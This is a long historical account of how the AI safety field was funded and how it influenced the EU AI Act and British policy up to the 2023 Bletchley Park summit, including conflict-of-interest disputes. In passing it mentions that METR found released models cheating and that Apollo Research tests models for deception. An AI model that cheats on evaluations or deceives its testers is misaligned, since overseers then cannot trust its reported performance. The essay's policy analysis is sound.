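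Stephen McAleese tallied the published grants in 2023 and counted about $336 million for AI safety up to that point. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds, reports that the organisation has put more than $205 million into "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. The two figures may overlap slightly or use different definitions, so their total of about half a billion dollars is rough.

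When one funder dominates a field, a researcher who annoys that funder has few other places to seek funding. The people involved also form a small circle. Very few of those who decide on AI safety grants seem to have made grants outside effective altruism. Transformer points out that Paul Christiano, who founded the research group from which METR grew and later became head of safety at the American government's AI testing centre, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

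Other donors included Tallinn, who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among other routes. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI an amount of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, worth about $665 million on paper. FLI could not sell it all at that price, but the gift still made it one of the richest organisations in the field, and it no longer needed Open Philanthropy's approval.

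For most of 2022 the field's future funding seemed to depend on Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His Future Fund opened in February. According to the *FTX Future Fund* page on Longterm Wiki, an AI-generated reference site, the fund made 262 grants worth $132 million in its first four months, including about $32 million for AI safety. In November FTX went bankrupt and the fund's whole team resigned. They said they did not expect to be able to honour the grants they had promised, and questioned whether the money had been legitimate. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

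Longterm Wiki estimates that about $160 million in promised grants never arrived, across all the causes that effective altruists supported. Months later, grantees were still cancelling projects and looking for replacement money. The bankruptcy lawyers could also ask some grantees to return money they had already received. The collapse left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy just as public interest in AI took off, and it made it easier for opponents to attack anyone with ties to effective altruism.

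### General-purpose AI and the European Union's AI Act

FLI's work on the European Union's AI Act is the best-documented lobbying effort of this period, because FLI's demands and the successive drafts of the Act are public.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI systems according to their intended use. A program for screening job applicants was high-risk, so its maker had to meet a long list of requirements, while a spam filter faced hardly any. A general-purpose model that could do both jobs and hundreds of others had no single intended use. The draft therefore effectively exempted developers of such models from several requirements, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. An adviser on the Act recalled in Fortune (2024) that most discussions before late 2022 were about narrow systems that make predictions.

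FLI noticed the gap early. In its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, dated 4 August 2021, it asked lawmakers to consider the full range of AI risks, including future ones. One example it gave was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which often completed sentences about Muslims with violence. Other groups raised the same problem in that consultation, as FLI staff acknowledge in Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*.

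That November Slovenia, then chairing the member states' negotiations in the Council of the European Union, proposed an article on general-purpose AI. FLI's staff now describe this as the first sign that the system had begun to adapt, though the article did not do what FLI wanted. Whoever put a general-purpose system to a high-risk use would have to make it comply, and the company that built the system would escape most duties. The law professor Lilian Edwards criticised this in an opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Open Future's *Ada Lovelace publishes expert opinion on regulating AI in Europe* (2022) quotes her opinion. Large American developers liked the arrangement much better, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes how they tried to shift responsibility to their customers.

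In May 2022 FLI responded with draft articles that legislators could insert directly into the Act. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) argues that a flaw in one model can spread to hundreds of products built on it, and that only the developer can find the flaw. A small European firm that rents an American model cannot inspect it, yet under the Slovenian text that firm would bear the legal burden. FLI took much of this argument from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI. The paper discusses small businesses, biased text and leaked personal data, which members of the European Parliament already cared about, and does not mention extinction.

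At least one of them, the German conservative Axel Voss, was receptive. He had put a version of FLI's definition of general-purpose AI into a draft opinion for the Parliament's legal committee. FLI itself mentions this, and it isn't clear who influenced whom.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, later blamed its timing for "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios", according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* But the draft Act already covered general-purpose AI. Mazzini recalled that the Council was a week from finishing its own draft when ChatGPT appeared, and the French, who chaired the talks after Slovenia, had been reworking the article on general-purpose AI since the spring. The Council's draft applied some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI, although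 it left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later.

ChatGPT made politicians care more. FLI's public call in March 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models added to the alarm, and a dozen members of the Parliament cited it when they promised rules tailored to such systems. AI ethics researchers from AI Now, Mozilla and the Distributed AI Research Institute added pressure that spring with a brief against exempting general-purpose AI. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* reports more than 50 other signatories. In June the Parliament voted to put duties directly on the developers.

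*The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, used internal documents to trace years of pressure from American technology companies for weaker rules. European companies also objected. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Cédric O, a former French digital minister, helped to start an open letter in which 150 of them warned that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness, and he pressed the French government to oppose rules on foundation models (also called general-purpose models). In *FLI Position Paper*, FLI's Brakel and Uuk (2023) replied that the success of European AI would depend on computing power, data and talent rather than regulation.

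In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy blocked binding rules for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) blames lobbying, and reports that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with industry. The group isn't neutral, since it campaigns against corporate influence and sided with FLI in this dispute, but officials have to publish those meetings.

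FLI argued in *Protect the EU AI Act* that voluntary codes were a weak substitute for law and would make the Act ineffective. It also signed a letter with unions and human-rights groups, which nearly 240,000 Europeans supported, according to Avaaz's *Human rights in the AI Act*. The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act became law in 2024. FLI got part of what it had asked for two years earlier.

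| What FLI asked for in May 2022 | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI by default | Yes |
| Put duties on the original developer as well as its customers | Yes. Developers must write technical documentation and help customers to comply |
| Meet the accuracy, robustness and security rules for high-risk systems in full, and the other rules as far as possible | No. General-purpose models have separate, lighter rules |
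| Assess foreseeable misuse and keep looking for new risks | Only for the most powerful models, whose developers must test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents |
| Pass an assessment involving an outside inspector before release | No |

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most powerful class if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. This threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's executive order, so it covers more models. The Centre for Future Generations' *EU AI Act* calls the threshold imperfect but the best available, and doubts that the authorities have enough staff to enforce the rules attached to it. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) welcomes the attempt to regulate ahead of the technology but also questions whether the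 rules can be enforced. Later amendments delayed the restrictions on high-risk applications, as *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* describes.

FLI's best claim to influence over the Act is that it was early. It raised the problem three months before any government did, and had a legal text ready while most people were still arguing about narrow systems. It also helped to defend the rules on general-purpose AI in late 2023. But the Act would probably have covered general-purpose AI in some form without FLI, because ALLAI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now wanted much the same thing, several of them would have pressed for it anyway, and ChatGPT made the subject impossible to drop. FLI's influence is easier to see in the timing and in the principle that developers have duties of their own. It did not win outside inspection, the demand that would have cost developers the most.

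### An outside study of the field

In 2022, while FLI was lobbying in Brussels, Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang began studying the culture of the AI safety field at Princeton. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Belfield had used the same term to explain the researchers' success, but Ahmed and her colleagues found the community more worrying.

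In Episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink*, Ahmed said that she and her colleagues began with FTX's Future Fund and looked at who was doing AI safety work, what they had studied, and which books and blogs had drawn them in. She also interviewed people in the field. According to Princeton CITP, a companion project looked at the daily work of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems follow human values.

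The paper names four mechanisms that hold the community together. One is online community-building, which took place both on forums such as LessWrong and through the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The organisation told readers to choose problems that are important, solvable and neglected, ranked AI risk near the top, and listed jobs in the field, including some at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Another is forecasting. Burden describes a well-known example, the "biological anchors" method, which estimates how much it would cost to train a model the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when somebody will be able to afford it. The method gave a 50% chance of world-transforming AI by 2055, and more than 10% by 2036. Such estimates rest on many judgement calls, but a student choosing a career could conclude from them that there may not be much time.

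Research papers are the third mechanism. Researchers often post them on forums or preprint sites without waiting for peer review, and colleagues build on them within days. The last mechanism is prize competitions, which draw newcomers to the questions that funders want answered. In 2022, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that would substantially change its views on AI, but FTX collapsed before the fund could pay.

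Ahmed and her colleagues complain that a fairly small, well-funded group produces its own claims, judges them by its own standards and then sends its members into companies, universities and government. Ahmed told Overthink that most of the people she interviewed were very earnest. But she thought nobody asked the field's leaders what everyone else stands to lose if those leaders are wrong, and that everyday regulation, on matters such as hate speech and copyright, was losing out. She later went further on Computer Says Maybe's *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describing a community sustained by an urgency that it keeps reproducing.

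The study is biased towards finding effective altruists because it starts from a list of grants by an effective altruist billionaire. Much of Russell's academic work, or The Future Society's work in Rwanda, would look different. The paper also appeared in a special issue on AI and the consolidation of power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the issue's editors think a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can say. Some of what Ahmed called speculative in 2022 has since been measured, such as the cheating that METR found in released models.

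The field is still criticised as insular, partly because people inside it agree with the charge. Euan McLean interviewed 17 safety researchers for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) and asked what mistakes their community had made. They disagreed a good deal, but common answers included being too insular, relying too much on theory and neglecting policy. Researchers in AI ethics are insular as well. In the published literature on AI safety and AI ethics, about 83% of co-author links join two people from the same field.

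Some insiders say the closeness is worth its drawbacks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Others said it is quicker to work with people they already know and trust. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. These are fair points about speed, but they don't address Ahmed's worry about who catches the mistakes.

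*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociological study, maps who works with whom on technical safety papers and finds that researchers with mixed credentials connect universities and AI companies. This makes the field less closed than its critics suggest, though links to AI companies do little to reassure anyone worried about its independence.

The most constructive reply, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), proposes a code of practice under which outsiders would check important safety claims. In a pilot, Navaie read ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations properly. The result is only indicative because the sample was small and had a single reader. Navaie is now extending it to at least 30 papers, with a second reader from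 outside.

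## January–October 2023: how extinction risk entered British policy

Rishi Sunak became prime minister in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He inherited a policy that treated AI mainly as a source of economic growth, and at first he kept to it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how that changed. The paper was written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which belongs to the field whose influence is in question, but many of the official documents are public, so readers can check its account against them.

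British politicians had mentioned AI catastrophes before 2023. In 2018 a House of Lords committee found many of the hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality", though it also suggested holding a global summit on AI ethics in London by the end of 2019. In 2019 Boris Johnson asked the United Nations General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but neither his speech nor the committee's report led to any policy.

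### March: a white paper and an open letter

On 29 March 2023 the UK government presented a white paper to Parliament. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* proposed that existing regulators apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, to the uses of AI in their own sectors, with no new law at first. Ministers thought that putting too much responsibility on foundation model developers would hamper innovation, while FLI was asking for nearly the opposite policy in Brussels.

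The white paper mentions existential risk in a box about a proposed central team for monitoring risks, as an example of a "high impact but low probability" danger, alongside the misuse of AI in biology. So officials already knew about the subject and had listed it among the risks to monitor.

On the same day, Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outsiders would audit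 compliance. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

The demand was narrower than many headlines suggested. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that most AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. The letter was also meant to appeal to a wider audience than people who feared extinction. It listed propaganda and lost jobs alongside the loss of control over civilisation, and its notes cite the AI ethics researchers Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru as well as Bostrom.

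Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, as did Emad Mostaque, who ran an AI company. The British signatories included Stuart Russell, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Ian Hogarth, an investor who would soon work for Sunak. The letter eventually received 31,810 signatures, but none of the leading companies paused.

Six months later, the Future of Life Institute said in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", though ChatGPT deserves more of the credit than this suggests. In Parliament, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in a debate and argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, dismissed the white paper as "toothless exhortation". Outside Parliament, PauseAI and ControlAI began campaigning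 that year.

### April and May: the taskforce and the company heads

In April the government allocated £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the taskforce that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. It would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* mentions safety often, but the money was for computing infrastructure and for bringing AI into public services, so that Britain would have its own "sovereign" capabilities. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired a government research agency, advised ministers while they looked for someone to lead the taskforce.

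On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. In their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they said they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Eight weeks earlier, the government's AI white paper had mentioned such threats as an example in a box. Growth was still a priority, and two days later Sunak discussed opportunities for it with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023).

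Accounts of the Downing Street meeting differ on who was persuading whom. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that the conversation began politely with the British economy, and then Sunak surprised his guests by raising the risks. Two people with knowledge of the meeting said he asked why the three had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Ritchie and colleagues write that the company heads argued that Britain could lead an international summit. The accounts may both be right, but the declaration came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Either Sunak had heard about it in advance, or the sources, recalling the meeting a year and a half later, confused two conversations.

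The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was a single sentence saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The organisation explained on the statement's web page that people found it difficult to voice such worries, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared them.

Hundreds of people signed the statement, including Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and professors from Chinese universities. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed. Hinton had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leaders from Meta had signed.

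FLI had asked companies to stop what they were doing, but the new statement made no request of them. That helps explain why the heads of three leading companies could sign it, and why some people suspected their motives. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. That is a fair question about the companies, since saying a product might end the world makes it sound impressive, but marketing is a poorer explanation for Hinton's support, because he had given up his job at one of them.

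### June: a summit and a new chairman

In early June, around the time of his first White House visit as prime minister, Sunak announced that Britain would host a world summit on AI safety later in the year. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were then "in a state of panic" because they had only begun to think about chatbots when the extinction statement appeared.

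A few days later Sunak told a technology conference in London that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". He said that the pioneers of AI were warning of extreme risks. He also announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised the government "early or priority access" to their models, so that officials could test them.

Nobody yet knew what that phrase meant. TIME reports that officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, which are the companies' most valuable secret. The companies refused. Officials then realised that they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface, dropped the request and privately admitted that they should never have made it. They also concluded that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than confronting them, because they could not test the models without the companies'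 consent.

On 18 June the government appointed Hogarth to chair the Taskforce. He ran a venture capital fund and had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018. He had also signed FLI's letter calling for a pause and argued in print that "we are not powerless to slow down this race". The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research before the summit a key focus of the work, but the budget stayed at £100 million. Within eight weeks, a fund set up mainly to help Britain build and use AI was also paying for research into its dangers.

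### How the summit came to be about "frontier AI"

The summit still needed a subject more precise than AI safety. Over the summer of 2023, people working on AI policy began to talk about "frontier AI regulation". A paper on the idea, with Anderljung as lead author, called for rules on the most powerful models, those that might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Only a handful of companies could afford the computing power to train them, so a government could regulate those few and leave everyone else alone. That must have appealed to ministers who had just promised light rules.

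Critics objected that such rules would concentrate power in the same few companies and focus attention on speculative threats to national security. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft also used the word "frontier" in the name of their new industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit. Four were about the risks of frontier AI and how to reduce them, and the last was to show how safe AI could do good. The technology secretary had met civil society groups the week before, nearly three months after Sunak announced a summit on safety. The groups could comment on the details, but the broad subject was already settled.

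Three days later the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) explained the change by citing the "potentially significant frontier risks" of systems that write software or model biology well. It said a neutral third party had to test such systems, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Sunak used the same phrase in a speech in October. When ministers told Parliament about the new name that September, they still described the £100 million as money to help Britain adopt safe AI.

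Civil servants had begun gathering their own advice before the company heads came to Downing Street. The Government Office for Science (2023) consulted more than 50 experts between April and September for a paper on frontier AI.

techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* lists Clifford, Bengio and Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, among the Taskforce's advisers. By the end of October, Hogarth had tripled the research team, which he credited with a combined 150 years of experience in frontier AI (Hogarth, 2023). The Taskforce also had 11 partner organisations, nine of which are named in techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*. Three are AI safety organisations: the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and ARC Evals (later METR). The others include Trail of Bits, a computer security firm, and Faculty, a British AI company.

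### The charge of capture

By then some journalists had concluded that a small network was steering the policy. In late October The Citizens, a British non-profit that does journalism on democracy and data, called the Taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest". It argued that big technology companies and effective altruists had together put a far-off apocalypse on the agenda, at the expense of harms AI was already doing. It said the companies benefited because talk of an apocalypse distracted people from those harms and justified rules that would keep out new competitors.

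The Citizens published a version of its findings in Byline Times as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. The article referred readers to a Politico story about "Silicon Valley doomers" and their effect on Sunak's plans. The Citizens also linked to Politico in its section on Paul Christiano.

Christiano had the most connections of the four people it investigated. He worked at OpenAI until 2021 and then co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the parent of ARC Evals. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, he was working for OpenAI, advising Open Philanthropy and sharing a home with its executive director, Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising ARC. Christiano was also a director of Ought, a research non-profit that received $5 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX fund.

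The serious concern is ARC, because Christiano was advising a government body that had chosen his organisation as a partner. Christiano's history with Karnofsky doesn't show that either man influenced Sunak. The Citizens could not establish whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and the department responsible for the Taskforce did not answer when Byline Times asked.

Clifford's connection was to DeepMind, whose co-founders Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Entrepreneur First in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First and taken leave from it to work for Sunak. The investments gave him a reason to stay on good terms with Hassabis, whose company the Taskforce was supposed to test, but it is less clear why they would have made him worry about extinction.

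In Bengio's case the money came from Google, which had given Mila, his research institute in Montreal, about $10 million since 2016. He had also co-founded Element AI, whose buyer, ServiceNow, agreed to pay $10 million to key employees including him. ServiceNow sold software to the British government, and Bengio remained an adviser to the company. Byline Times acknowledged that Mila's reliance on Google might reflect a wider shortage of public money for research. Bengio was also telling governments that the technology Google was building might kill everyone, which counts against the suggestion that Google was paying for his opinions.

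The fourth was David Krueger, who had studied under Bengio. Funders tied to effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had supported his work with five grants totalling about $2.3 million. Byline Times wrote that he had received the money "personally", which is probably misleading, because academic grants of that size normally pay for students and equipment. But the total shows how much of his research depended on a few like-minded donors. He had also mentored people for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

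Neither publication printed a reply from any of the four. The government's answers were mostly about Hogarth, who as an investor had the most obvious conflicts. When the government appointed him, it said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. In September Baroness Stowell, who chaired a House of Lords committee, asked for details. The most senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied that there had been a full review and that the official and Hogarth had signed a statement of the agreed measures. The official refused to publish it because it was commercially sensitive.

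For everyone else, the Taskforce promised that appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. Byline Times asked what that meant in practice and got no answer. The measures may have been adequate, but outsiders could not check them, which was awkward for a body whose main argument was that AI companies should not assess the safety of their own systems.

The order of events also counts against the charge in its simplest form.

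| Date in 2023 | Decision | Which of the people criticised had a role |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | £100 million for the Taskforce, mainly for growth | Clifford |
| Early June | World summit on AI safety | Clifford |
| 18 June | Taskforce turns towards safety research | Clifford; Hogarth appointed the same day |
| 4 September | Summit to focus on frontier AI | Clifford, Hogarth |
| 7 September | Taskforce renamed and advisers announced | Clifford, Hogarth, Bengio, Christiano, Krueger |

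Bengio, Christiano and Krueger received their public roles after Sunak had committed to the summit, so those appointments can't explain his decision, though they might explain what the Taskforce studied afterwards. Clifford is the exception, since he was advising the prime minister from the spring. Some of the others may also have given informal advice earlier, but such advice leaves few traces.

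The charge also combines two groups that wanted different things. Many people in AI safety wanted binding rules or a halt, and the companies wanted to keep building. The groups overlapped, as Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI shows. But the government gave the campaigners a summit and a testing team and adopted their vocabulary, while the companies avoided both a pause and a law. Sunak said in his October speech that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The government had already promised this in its March white paper, so the companies may not have needed secret influence to get it.

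### Why Sunak changed course

ChatGPT's success explains why the prime minister was thinking about AI, but not why the government turned to extinction risk. The white paper came out four months after ChatGPT and still confined existential risk to a text box. A government alarmed only by a popular chatbot might equally have held a summit on jobs or cheating in schools.

The scientists' warnings fit the dates better. Hinton's departure from Google, the extinction statement and the announcement of the summit all came within about six weeks, and Sunak cited the pioneers of AI when he explained his policy. But the warnings weren't entirely separate from the network. Although the scientists were independent and had their own opinions, an AI safety organisation wrote the extinction statement, collected the signatures and sent out the press release.

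Sunak's ambition for Britain explains why he responded with a summit. The country had left the European Union and could not match American companies or the size of the EU's market. But it had DeepMind, strong universities and a prime minister with friends in Silicon Valley, and no other government had yet claimed AI safety as its subject. In June Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", although his government was not planning to regulate. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, written for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Gill acknowledged complaints about a narrow guest list and a doom-laden agenda but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead.

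Sunak's wish for an international role was probably the main reason for the decision to hold a summit. Scientists and company heads gave him a subject that only a few countries had taken seriously. AI safety organisations had more influence over the summit's content, because they had spent years developing arguments and tests and training people, and the government had few other places to turn when it suddenly wanted all of these. Critics were right to ask who else might have been consulted, but this influence does not come close to showing that the network made the decision for Sunak.

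### Sunak's job at Anthropic

The suspicion returned in October 2025, when Sunak's paid part-time job as a senior adviser to Anthropic became public. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which former ministers must consult about such jobs, called him "the driving force" behind the 2023 summit in its advice letter, *Business Appointment Application* (2025). The committee did not think anyone could reasonably see the job as a reward for decisions he made in office. He had held no one-to-one meetings with Anthropic as prime minister, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. Sunak said Anthropic had approached him only after he stepped down as leader of the opposition, and that he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

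This is useful evidence against a crude bargain, but the committee relied largely on what Sunak and the Cabinet Office told it. It also accepted that his policies could be seen as benefiting a company like Anthropic, directly or indirectly. It repeated the Cabinet Office's point that the government's agreements with Anthropic dated from after he left office. That is true of the formal agreements, such as a memorandum of understanding signed in February 2025, but it leaves out the promise of early access to models that Sunak obtained from Anthropic and its two rivals in 2023 and announced himself.

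The committee told him not to lobby the British government for Anthropic or advise the company on government contracts, and to keep to broad advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics. Those restrictions expired in July 2026, two years after his last day as a minister, although a separate rule bars members of Parliament from paid lobbying.

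## November 2023: the Bletchley Park summit

The AI Safety Summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Ministers had chosen its subject, frontier AI, in September, but outside organisations could still influence what companies and governments promised there. Some spent the autumn trying to do so, while others campaigned against the choice of subject and guests.

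### The guest list

In October Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, announced a limit of 100 guests and blamed the small venue, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. About 150 people came. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees has 120 entries, so most of the governments and organisations on it probably sent one person. The entries are 46 bodies from academia and civil society, 40 from industry, 27 foreign governments and seven international organisations.

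The table sorts the academic and civil society guests by whether they work mainly on severe risks from AI or on harms it causes now. Organisations that do neither count as general, regardless of their delegates' views. RealML and Responsible AI UK were hard to place, but they count as ethics groups because they signed a statement during the summit about present harms.

| Kind of body | Number | Which |
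|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisations | 6 | Alignment Research Center, Center for AI Safety, Centre for the Governance of AI, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Concordia AI, Future of Life Institute |
| AI ethics and digital-rights groups | 7 | Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla Foundation, RealML, Responsible AI UK |
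| General research and other bodies | 33 | Universities, national academies, think tanks such as Brookings and RAND, and Open Philanthropy |
| Industry, as the government listed it | 40 | AI developers, chipmakers, trade bodies and others |

Safety and ethics groups were about equal in number, and industry outnumbered the two together by three to one. A few bodies could go in a different row. Open Philanthropy funded much of the AI safety field but also gave to many other causes. Apollo Research tests models for deception and was then a non-profit, but the government listed it under industry. Counting it as a safety organisation would bring that group to seven. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* counted 34 technology companies among the 40 industry bodies and found that half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States.

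The 33 general bodies included people with firm opinions. Academics and fellows from five of them (Berkeley, Brookings, Columbia, Stanford and the Institute for Advanced Study) signed the statement about present harms. But Yoshua Bengio of Mila, also one of the 33, had signed the statement on extinction in May.

The list included no trade unions or large human-rights campaign groups. MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI were also missing, and PauseAI protested outside. The government mostly chose researchers and policy advisers, whichever risks worried them, over people who organise workers or the public.

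### What a seat was worth

The first day was the useful part of the summit for most guests from outside government and industry. The UK government's programme had eight round tables that day. Four were about risks: misuse, sudden leaps in ability, loss of control, and effects on society such as bias and election disruption. At the other four, delegates discussed what AI developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. Academics or people from civil society chaired four of the round tables, but none of the chairs came from an AI safety organisation.

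The sessions were closed, and the summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) report opinions without naming who held them. At the round table on loss of control, participants thought that existing models posed no existential risk but that nobody could rule it out for future ones. They also said that restrictions on some frontier AI development, or "potentially even a pause", might be suitable. A pause had been the central demand of the Future of Life Institute's open letter seven months earlier.

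The record also includes the views of critics of the agenda. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the session on society. The session's summary describes AI's possible effects on democracy, human rights and fairness as an "existential threat".

Delegates could also question the companies in person. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* that the companies' descriptions of their own policies sounded very nice but were "a bit like school kids marking their own homework".

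On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of governments, companies and experts, who reached the summit's most concrete agreement. Governments would work with companies to test new models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. The UK government's record of the agreement lists no non-profits among the participants. The government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) mentions unnamed representatives of civil society at that day's discussions, so a few may have attended without being parties to the agreement. Meanwhile, British ministers chaired sessions with their foreign counterparts. The UK government's notes on these sessions show particular concern about AI-generated disinformation, because many countries were due to hold elections the following year.

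### From proposals to published safety policies

Before the summit, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that had been pressing ministers on extreme risks since 2021, set out its hopes in *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit*. It wanted to move from broad voluntary promises towards rules that governments could enforce. It hoped companies would make promises detailed enough for outsiders to check, and governments would commit to making AI companies report on their work. CLTR thought reporting requirements were a good first demand because governments could introduce them while still arguing about the rest of the law.

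CLTR also expected negotiators to settle many of the agreements before the summit, so it started work early. It ran workshops on foundation models with RAND Europe and the government's Office for AI, and talked to several teams in the technology department. TIME reported that autumn that Jess Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy, was spending much of her time advising British officials.

On 27 October the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a paper on what a good company safety policy might contain. It covers nine areas, which researchers at Cambridge later broke down into 42 practices. One area is "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, what precautions it will take as its models approach that level, and when it will stop if the precautions are not ready. The others include testing, protecting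 models from theft, labelling AI-generated material and sharing information with governments.

After the summit, the think tank CLTR said in *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events* that it had contributed to and reviewed parts of this paper, especially those on reporting, information sharing and how companies manage risk internally. The claim is plausible, since the paper covers all of these and CLTR had been working on reporting for months. But the evidence is mainly CLTR's own statement, because the government thanked research institutes, companies and civil society only in general terms.

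The paper also lacked the force CLTR had wanted. The government described it as a "potential menu" and said it was not policy that companies had to follow. CLTR got some of its ideas into an official document, but it did not get the commitment to compulsory reporting it had hoped for from governments. Whittlestone then began advising the department on regulation one day a week, which gave CLTR another chance to make its case inside government.

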